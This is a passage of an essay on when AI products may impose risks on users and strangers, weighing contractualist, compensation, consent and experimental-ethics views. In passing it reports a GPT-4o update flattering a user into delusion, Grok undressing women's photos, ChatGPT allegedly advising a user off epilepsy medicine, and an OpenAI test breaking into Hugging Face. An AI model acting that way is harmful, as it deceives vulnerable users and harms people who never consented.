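Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's complaint about dying is far stronger than any one person's complaint about discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many others would benefit. In Scanlon's own example, a man named Jones is trapped under electrical equipment and in severe pain. Rescuers can either interrupt a World Cup match for twenty minutes to free him immediately or leave him there for an hour until it ends. Hundreds of millions are watching, but none of them would lose more than twenty minutes of football, so Scanlon says the rescuers must free Jones immediately.

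The same reasoning seems to rule out the AI agent, since somebody loses $100,000 and no user would lose more than $200 if the agent didn't exist. But that conclusion is odd when the losers are users, because each had good odds of coming out ahead. Whether contractualists have to accept it depends on when they judge the risk.

### Before the harm or after it

Some contractualists take the ex post view, judging a risk by the expected outcome for the person it hurts most. On this view the loss of $100,000 counts in full, and allowing the agent is wrong in both cases. Others take the ex ante view, judging the risk beforehand and discounting each loss by its probability. No user can complain on this view, since each expects to gain $190. But each non-user expects to lose $1,000, which is more than the $200 any user would give up if the agent were banned. The ex ante view therefore distinguishes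 the two cases, which the Kaldor–Hicks test does not.

The best-known defence of judging beforehand is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In his main example, as presented in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

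If Ann were the only child, her parents would want the riskier vaccine. Rüger scores full health as 10, death as 0 and life with a paralysed leg as 8. The safe vaccine would leave Ann with a paralysed leg, so it scores 8, while the risky one averages 9.99. These scores are the same for every child, so Frick would choose the risky vaccine for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. He could tell each family that he had done what was best for their child on the evidence he had. Someone who judged the choice by how each child ends up would have to pick the safe vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who is disabled.

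Frick's answer changes if doctors know in advance which 1,000 children a vaccine won't protect. Those children have nothing to gain from it, so he would rather use the vaccine that paralyses. The non-users are in a similar position, because they also know beforehand that they will lose. Scanlon originally judged risks by their outcomes but has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

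Rüger thinks he shouldn't have. In one of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one weak box or the 25 strong ones. Shooting at the weak box will kill the hostage inside. Shooting at the strong ones will disfigure the 25 people in them with flying glass, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so judging beforehand, you would let him kill whoever is in the weak box.

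Painting the boxes shouldn't change whether a person may be killed to spare others a minor injury, and Rüger is right to be troubled by the idea that it does. That idea suggests that a company could make a risk easier to justify by not finding out who bears it. A chatbot developer that never checks which users are prone to delusions could say that every user had the same good odds.

Frick partly answers this by allowing people to act on ignorance when finding out more would demand more than anyone could fairly expect of them. That excuses a doctor who lacks an expensive genetic test, but it is less of an excuse for a developer that already holds millions of conversations and could search them for signs of distress. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting harms by their objective risk, whatever people know. The hostage in the weak box would then keep her full complaint,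 because her position was already fixed. Rüger, however, doubts that objective physical probabilities exist.

Judging beforehand can also make harm to strangers look more acceptable merely because the risk is spread over more people. If the 10,000 losers came from 10 million non-users instead of 1 million, each non-user would expect to lose only $100. That is less than the $200 a user would give up, so the agent becomes acceptable on a simple comparison of complaints, even though the same number of strangers lose the same amount. Morgan-Knapp avoids this with a stricter rule, under which nobody's expected result may be negative. His rule seems better for people who gain nothing from a product, because even a small expected loss is one that somebody else has chosen for them.

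### Whether the objection would forbid ordinary life

The obvious reply is that such rules would stop everyone from doing anything. Driving to a café might kill a pedestrian. Morgan-Knapp points out that even going to bed could cause a death, if you sleep through a call from a telemarketer who then goes home early and is struck by lightning. Fried borrows the term "moral gridlock" for this result. She observes that Scanlon himself tries to avoid it by saying that a ban on air travel would be "too confining". In her view, this lets small benefits to many outweigh grave harm to a few after all.

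When people share a risk, judging it beforehand solves the problem. Everyone gains from being free to drive and sleep, so nobody has good grounds to object. Fried replies that contractualists who reason this way reach the same answer as cost-benefit analysis, but with a longer argument. She is right about most accidents, and Morgan-Knapp agrees with her where everyone faces the same risks and benefits. He thinks the two approaches give different answers when one can tell beforehand who is likely to lose.

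The standard example of such losers is a group of Amish farmers who live under a flight path. They never fly, but debris from a plane could hit them. Giving them a veto would ground every airline. Morgan-Knapp would instead let the planes fly with more safety measures than a cost-benefit analysis would justify, or with some of the benefits going to the farmers, until none of the farmers expects to lose. His proposal shows that people can object to a product's terms without objecting to the product itself, though whether paying people can make a risk acceptable is a separate question.

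Even judging afterwards forbids less than it seems to. Endörfer, who defends that view, counts only foreseeable harm, meaning that a practice can be expected to hurt at least one person. A single drive to a café falls far below this threshold, but a fault that kills one user in 10 million exceeds it if the product has 100 million users, because it can be expected to kill ten of them. Endörfer would also let ambulances speed if this kills one person and saves two, since lives are at stake on both sides. But where the only benefit is convenience, he is willing to say that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people's homes. Many readers will think that goes too far. He answers that the alternative is to let people die for comparatively minor benefits to others.

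Frick's view has the opposite problem. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on safety equipment that cuts 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%, although the equipment could be expected to save two lives. If it did the same for 1,000 miners, it could be expected to save twenty, and Frick admits that in this case his theory "goes too far" and needs help from other principles. So he too gives weight to the number of lives saved when the difference is large enough.

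Keating accepts that society has to trade lives for other things but denies that it has to do so at market prices. He would allow a significant risk of death only for something of comparable value. He finds a stricter standard than cost-benefit analysis in parts of American safety law, which require companies to reduce some risks as far as feasible. Companies may stop only where further reductions would threaten the activity's long-run survival.

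After the manufacturer fits the $20 sensor to its household robot, each robot still carries $10 of expected harm. A further $30 fix would fail a cost-benefit test, so leaving it out wouldn't be negligent. Keating's standard would require the fix anyway if the remaining risk counted as significant and people would still buy robots at the higher price. The standard permits ordinary life and most new technology, but it makes both more expensive.

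### The victims of delay

Andreessen's argument is strongest when the delayed benefit would save lives. 4brad's *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* compares driverless cars with teenagers, whom society allows on the road while they learn. According to the article, accepting similar risks from the cars could save millions of lives. Suppose an early release causes 500 extra deaths but makes a system that saves 10,000 lives a year available one year sooner. Even Endörfer could accept that trade, because the harms on both sides are comparable and far more people would die if the cars came later.

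But AI is many products, and delaying one doesn't always delay the others. A company can spend three more months testing a companion chatbot without delaying a cancer treatment. Fortune (2023) asked in reply to Andreessen whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That question is somewhat dated, because in September 2026 the heads of leading developers backed a slowdown in their most advanced models, which both scientists and teenagers use. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could end. If holding back an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder, then releasing one that kills people must be too, so calling them murder doesn't help us choose between delay and release.

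The cost of a delay also depends on its length and on how people use the time. Suppose the AI agent would be on the market for ten years if released now, with yearly gains of $20 billion and yearly losses of $1 billion, for a net gain of $190 billion. If the developer could remove the fault by delaying release for less than six months, the net gain would be larger, so even someone who cares only about the total should want the developer to wait.

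That assumes the fault would otherwise last all ten years. If customers and courts would force a fix after two years, the losses would stop at $2 billion, and a delay would be worth its cost only if it lasted no more than about five weeks. The case for releasing early and fixing problems later therefore depends on how well markets correct harm. The case is weaker for the non-users, who lose nothing by waiting, and a fix after two years would come too late for 20,000 of them.

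### Harms that are still wrong

If a product hurts a user even though its expected benefits to her outweighed its risks and the developer had made it about as safe as it could, she has had terrible luck. On most of these views, nobody wronged her by selling it, though she may still have a claim to help.

The women whom Grok digitally undressed are in a different position. They faced a risk for the sake of other people's amusement, and most had nothing to gain. Their complaint doesn't depend on how likely the harm was either. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires at a stranger's legs and pays in full for any damage. Contractualists of both kinds still condemn him, because people can reject some treatment for what it is as well as for the harm it does them. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer follows here, counts stigmatising and discriminatory treatment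 as examples. Making a sexual picture of a woman without her consent is surely another.

People can also object to a risk when the developer could have provided a similar benefit more safely. This objection applies to many harms to customers, including some that would also fail a cost-benefit test. Whether a safer alternative existed is the right question to ask about the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 for its technical skills, even though it still flattered people. The model wrote better code for programmers, but it also agreed with a user who was sliding into delusion. If OpenAI could have removed the flattery within a few weeks and kept most of the gains, that user had a strong complaint about every month it waited. If the only alternative was a much worse model for hundreds of millions of people, his complaint is weaker, though a contractualist who judges the risk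 after its outcome is known would still uphold it if he died.

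## Whether compensation or consent makes the harm acceptable

The AI agent passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if its users never pay the 10,000 strangers who lose $100,000 each. If the users do pay each stranger the full $100,000, it is much less obvious what the strangers can still complain about. They might also have less to complain about if they had agreed to the risk beforehand.

### What full payment leaves out

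In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended a minimal state, describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross if she consents. He asks why the law should ever forbid people to cross it without her consent if they fully compensate her afterwards, meaning that she ends up no worse off than if they had left her alone.

One problem is who gets the gains. Suppose an AI company would pay up to $50,000 for a novelist's private letters as training data, and she would accept no less than $10,000. If the company has to ask, they will agree on a price in between, and both gain. If it can take the letters and compensate her later, it owes her $10,000 and keeps the whole $40,000 gain. Nozick thinks this is unfair. He concedes that nobody has a good theory of the fair price, but says the best way to find out what she would have agreed to is to negotiate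 with her. Like the novelist whose letters are taken, the 10,000 strangers only break even, while the users keep $19 billion.

Another problem is that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it was a good bargain. But if a stranger says he may break that person's arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, the person will spend the month afraid and get nothing for it if the attack never comes. By contrast, he wouldn't worry about possibly losing his car if he knew he would be fully compensated. Nozick concludes that the public has a stake in forbidding assault even if every victim gets paid, because a system that allowed it would frighten many people who never become victims.

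Nozick adds that people may fear humiliation and disgrace even if they know they would be compensated. Damages paid to the women whom Grok digitally undressed don't compensate a woman who has stopped posting photographs for fear of the same treatment. But Nozick wonders whether people who grew up among such acts would get used to them, which would make fear a shallow reason for a ban. The argument also doesn't apply to the many AI errors that frighten nobody, such as a botched hotel booking.

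Nozick would let some activities go ahead without consent, on condition of payment afterwards, when nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be or when finding her would cost more than the activity is worth. One of his reasons is that if the law punished every accident, people could never feel safe from punishment, however careful they were. He admits that he has no precise rule for choosing which activities to allow. A developer whose agent will hurt 10,000 unknown people could appeal to this exception. xAI couldn't do so for a photograph that a woman had posted on her own X account, because X could have asked her before letting Grok alter it.

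A company can also pay people for the risk instead of the injury. Giving each of the 1 million non-users $1,000 in advance would cost the same $1 billion, and they could pool the money to compensate those who are injured. Nozick considers this fairer than a trade suggested by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which people allow one another to impose normal risks. But calculating and paying for every small risk would be enormously expensive, so Nozick accepts that society may need something like Fried's trade, though he points out that children who die from other people's risks never get to impose risks in return.

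For pollution, he proposes a test much like Kaldor and Hicks's, but adds that if an activity passes, the people who benefit from it should actually pay.

### Damages as a price or as the response to a wrong

Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, distinguished between a price, which people pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. A parking fee is a price and a parking fine is a sanction, even if both are $50.

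Suppose the law requires a developer to test a model for ten weeks before release, and each week the developer skips adds $1 million of expected harm.

| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Developer owes, if damages are a price | Developer owes, if damages are a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $9 million | $9 million | $0 |
| 10 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 9 | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
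| 8 | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |

If a week of testing costs $2 million, a developer that faces a price will skip the tenth week, because it would save only $1 million in damages, but a developer that faces a sanction will do the tenth week, because skipping it would cost $11 million. According to Living Economics, an economics website that summarises Cooter's article, this sudden jump in cost reinforces people's tendency to obey the law. Prices work better when compliance costs vary a lot between companies, because they let each company decide how much safety to buy.

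But a developer that expects to pay the sanction only one time in twenty can treat it as a price too. It would count the $11 million as an expected $550,000 and skip the tenth week.

Polinsky and Shavell, who doubt that product lawsuits are worth their cost, judge damages by how much safety and compensation they provide for the money. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this leaves out a basic purpose of suing, which is to let people hold to account a company that wrongfully injured them. In one of their examples, a man takes a painkiller as prescribed and has a debilitating heart attack. The manufacturer knew of studies suggesting a fourfold increase in risk, fought the regulator over a warning, and had its sales staff tell doctors not to worry. Customers can stop buying from the company and regulators can fine it, but neither response makes it answer to him. He also can't force a legislature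 or an agency to take up his case, but he can force the company to respond in court.

Goldberg and Zipursky accept that people sometimes abuse this power and that good claims sometimes fail. Secret settlements, like those in the Character.AI cases, also provide less of what Goldberg and Zipursky value, because they compensate the family without giving the public an explanation.

The two views of damages differ most over a company that knows in advance that its product will harm people. Suppose the manufacturer of the household robot expects forty stabbings if it releases the robot now, with damages of $1 million each, and a six-month delay to fix the fault would cost it $60 million. It sets aside $40 million for damages and releases the robot without telling buyers about the fault.

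If damages are a price, the manufacturer has paid what it owes and has $20 million left over. The release might not even count as careless under the comparison courts use for negligence, B < P × L, because the fix costs more than the injuries. If damages are a response to a wrong, the $40 million counts against the manufacturer because it shows that the company knew people would get hurt and went ahead with the release. It owes the victims that money, but paying them doesn't entitle it to do the same again next year.

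Someone who thinks of damages as a price could point out that hospitals also know some operations will go wrong, and insure themselves against the claims. A company can therefore foresee injuries and budget for them without doing anything wrong. But a surgical patient knows roughly what can go wrong and accepts the risk for her own benefit, and a good surgeon takes the precautions available. The robot's manufacturer chose not to make an available fix, and it hid the fault from the people who would live with the robot.

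### Losses that money does not repair

Victims often get less than full compensation even for losses that are easy to measure. Goldberg and Zipursky give an example that they think is probably common. Jones has $70,000 of financial losses that his own insurance doesn't cover, and he also claims $100,000 for pain and suffering. The company settles for $100,000. His lawyer takes $33,000 and his insurer reclaims $10,000, so Jones keeps $57,000, which is $13,000 less than his financial losses and leaves nothing for pain and suffering.

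Nobody can compensate the dead, but Nozick describes a way to pay people while they are alive. Suppose a company must pay $5 million to the estate of anyone its product kills, and each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it. Each person could sell the right to that payment for up to $50 and spend the money now. People might reasonably accept this arrangement beforehand, but anyone who dies will have received at most $50 for her life, and Nozick admits that the scheme doesn't fully compensate any actual victim.

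Sometimes nobody can identify the victims. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals that each reach 1,000 people and give five of them cancer. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, which researchers can detect, but they can't tell which five patients the chemical made ill. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which looks like chance variation.

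A court could give each of the 15 leukaemia patients a third of the usual damages. The company would then pay the right total, but each of its five victims would get only a third of their loss, and ten people would get money for an illness the company didn't cause. The five extra lung cancer patients would probably get nothing. If chatbots slightly increase the rate of a common illness such as depression, their victims will be in a similar position to the leukaemia patients or the lung cancer patients, depending on how good the studies are.

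Damages aren't enough when they can't repair the loss, though they still matter, since a family that has lost a parent still has rent to pay. A company can refund a bad booking, but it can't make a woman's colleagues forget a picture they have seen. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation can correct an unfair risk if the risk is reversible, and that fairness depends more on the precautions people take beforehand when it is irreversible.

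### What people have agreed to

If Nozick is right that consent can permit an act that would otherwise violate a person's rights, a company might not need to compensate people who agreed to the risk. Some users of AI agree in a meaningful sense. For example, an adult who reads a warning that a chatbot invents facts, and then asks it for a recipe, has little to complain about if the recipe turns out badly.

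Accepting the terms of use is different, because a user usually learns more from them about the limits on her right to sue than about what the product might do to her. Even if ChatGPT's terms made Bowen Wan responsible for how she used its advice, she could have accepted them without expecting it to plan her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine, as her parents allege it did. A limit on damages also determines only who pays for an injury, so a user can agree to it without agreeing to the conduct that injures her.

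Third parties haven't consented to the risk. Suzanne Adams, whose son used ChatGPT, didn't agree to bear the risks of his use, and Hugging Face didn't agree to be part of OpenAI's security test. Children may accept an app's terms, but a 15-year-old can't be expected to judge how months of conversation with an invented character will affect him. His parents can decide for him only if they know he uses the app and what it does.

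Even a careful adult can't consent to a specific danger that the developer hasn't discovered. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so it couldn't have told users how much the new version would flatter them. A developer could honestly warn that its model may behave in unforeseen ways, and some people would accept that, as test pilots do. But a user can't weigh a risk described so vaguely, and if the warning were enough to excuse developers, they would have less reason to look for dangers themselves.

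Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict and would bring back moral gridlock, or what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two well-known answers. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the arrangement with the best average result, and John Rawls thought they would choose the one whose worst position is best. With 100 million users and 1 million non-users, the AI agent brings an average gain of about $188 a person, so it is acceptable under Harsanyi's rule. Rawls proposed his rule for whole societies, but applied here it would rule out the agent unless the person who loses $100,000 were compensated. Hypothetical consent therefore settles little, because what people would agree to depends on how to treat risk, and that is already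 in dispute.

### Release as an experiment on the public

A new cancer drug goes through years of trials before doctors can prescribe it widely, while a developer can release a new chatbot to millions of people in a day. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that releasing a technology with little operating experience behind it is also an experiment, even if nobody calls it one. Google's computerised glasses were experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a familiar design, because nobody could know their social effects before people wore them.

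Van de Poel starts from what he calls the control dilemma, an idea from the technology scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and keeping the ability to stop.

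An engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent for such experiments, with a representative group consenting on behalf of everyone affected. Van de Poel argues that if the group has to be unanimous, a single objector can block something very useful, and that if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether this is still informed consent. He adds that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

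He therefore goes back to the broader principles behind medical research ethics. He adapts three sets of rules, including the Nuremberg Code that followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, into 16 conditions for new technology. The table groups them under his four principles, with an example of how each might apply to a chatbot.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
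| Avoid harm | Try other ways of learning first; monitor; be able to stop or adapt; contain risks; scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; protect society's resilience | Test for flattery, then release to a small group and follow it for months |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Name who can withdraw a model, and on what evidence |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | Tell users what the trial is about and let them keep the old version |
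| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Keep teenagers out until researchers have studied adults |

OpenAI met some of these conditions with the GPT-4o update. It ran a small trial first and could restore the old version quickly, but it had no good way to monitor flattery. The Hugging Face break-in was a worse failure by these standards, because OpenAI didn't contain the test and Hugging Face couldn't withdraw from it.

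Democratic approval is the hardest condition to apply. Developers update their models constantly, and no legislature could consider each update. Van de Poel presents the conditions as duties that other moral reasons can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist. A regulator could approve a general procedure for routine updates and closely review new kinds of products, such as AI companions for children. That would keep some public control, although the regulator would have to judge which updates were routine.

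Defenders of quick release can reply that ordinary regulated products also reveal some of their harms only in use. Before airbags became widespread around 1990, engineers crash-tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers reduced them by studying real accidents. Many countries require drug companies to monitor drugs for side effects after they go on sale.

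This reply defeats the demand that developers discover every harm before release, but not van de Poel's view, which assumes there will be surprises and is largely about how to prepare for them. The airbag engineers tested thoroughly before release and studied the accidents afterwards. A developer relying on their example would have to do both.

### A fair share, precautions and a say

Hansson looks for a rule that protects people from risks others create without stopping ordinary life. He begins with a right not to face such risks, then asks when something can override it.

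A risk isn't acceptable just because someone else gains more from it than the person at risk might lose, since she could then bear every risk for other people's benefit. But requiring her to gain from each risk would forbid most driving, because she gets nothing from most strangers' trips. People can solve this by trading risks, so that she accepts the risk from their cars and they accept the risk from hers. They can also trade risks of different kinds. For example, she may accept pollution on her street from a factory whose products she never buys, while people in a distant town accept pollution from a factory that makes something she uses every day.

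But such a system could expose one class of workers to nearly all the danger while leaving them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore ends with the rule that a person's exposure to a risk must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this proposal preliminary, and its effect depends heavily on what counts as the system. If the system includes all modern technology, nearly everyone benefits and a developer could justify almost anything. The rule would ban a chatbot treated as a system of its own, because people who don't use it get no benefit. A sensible middle option would be to group AI products with similar risks and ask whether the same people keep losing.

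The rule also needs someone to apply it who isn't the company making the money. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looks for combinations that are ethically troubling. Applied to AI, his categories might look like this:

| | Faces the risk | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
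| Developer | Partly, through sales and lawsuits | Yes | Yes |
| Informed adult user | Yes | Yes | For herself |
| Child who uses a companion chatbot | Yes | Perhaps | Hardly |
| Woman whom Grok undressed | Yes | No | No |

The woman in the last row has the strongest claim to a say. This could be a setting that stops Grok from altering her photographs, or a regulator that has to hear complaints like hers before approving the tool, and needn't be a veto over image generators. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* discusses the further demand that those who create risks take reasonably available precautions, so that each person who bears a risk can expect to gain more than she loses.

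These demands change what the manufacturer facing the $60 million delay should do. A cost-benefit test favours releasing the robot, and banning it might be too strict if it helps disabled people live at home. But the manufacturer could tell buyers about the fault and stop the robot from handling knives until the fix is ready. Buyers would have to load the dishwasher themselves for six months, but most would presumably prefer that to the risk of a stabbing.

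Suppose two companies each sell 100,000 robots, and both expect their robots to hurt someone. The first spends $2 million fitting a $20 sensor to every robot and still expects one stabbing. The second leaves the sensor off and expects eleven. The ten extra stabbings do $10 million of harm, so the sensor would be cheaper if the second company had to pay for all of them. But if only 15% of that harm leads to damages, the company pays $1.5 million and saves $500,000 by leaving the sensor off. A company that budgets for injuries it could cheaply prevent is often relying on some victims receiving no compensation.

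The first company has accepted a risk that remained after reasonable care, and selling the robot may be fair if the people around it know of the risk and share in the benefits. There is still a good case for adding $10 to the price of each robot to compensate the one person who was stabbed, since 100,000 households benefited from the machines. The second company also owes its victims money, but paying them all would not make it morally equivalent to the first, because it let ten more people get stabbed to save $5 a robot.
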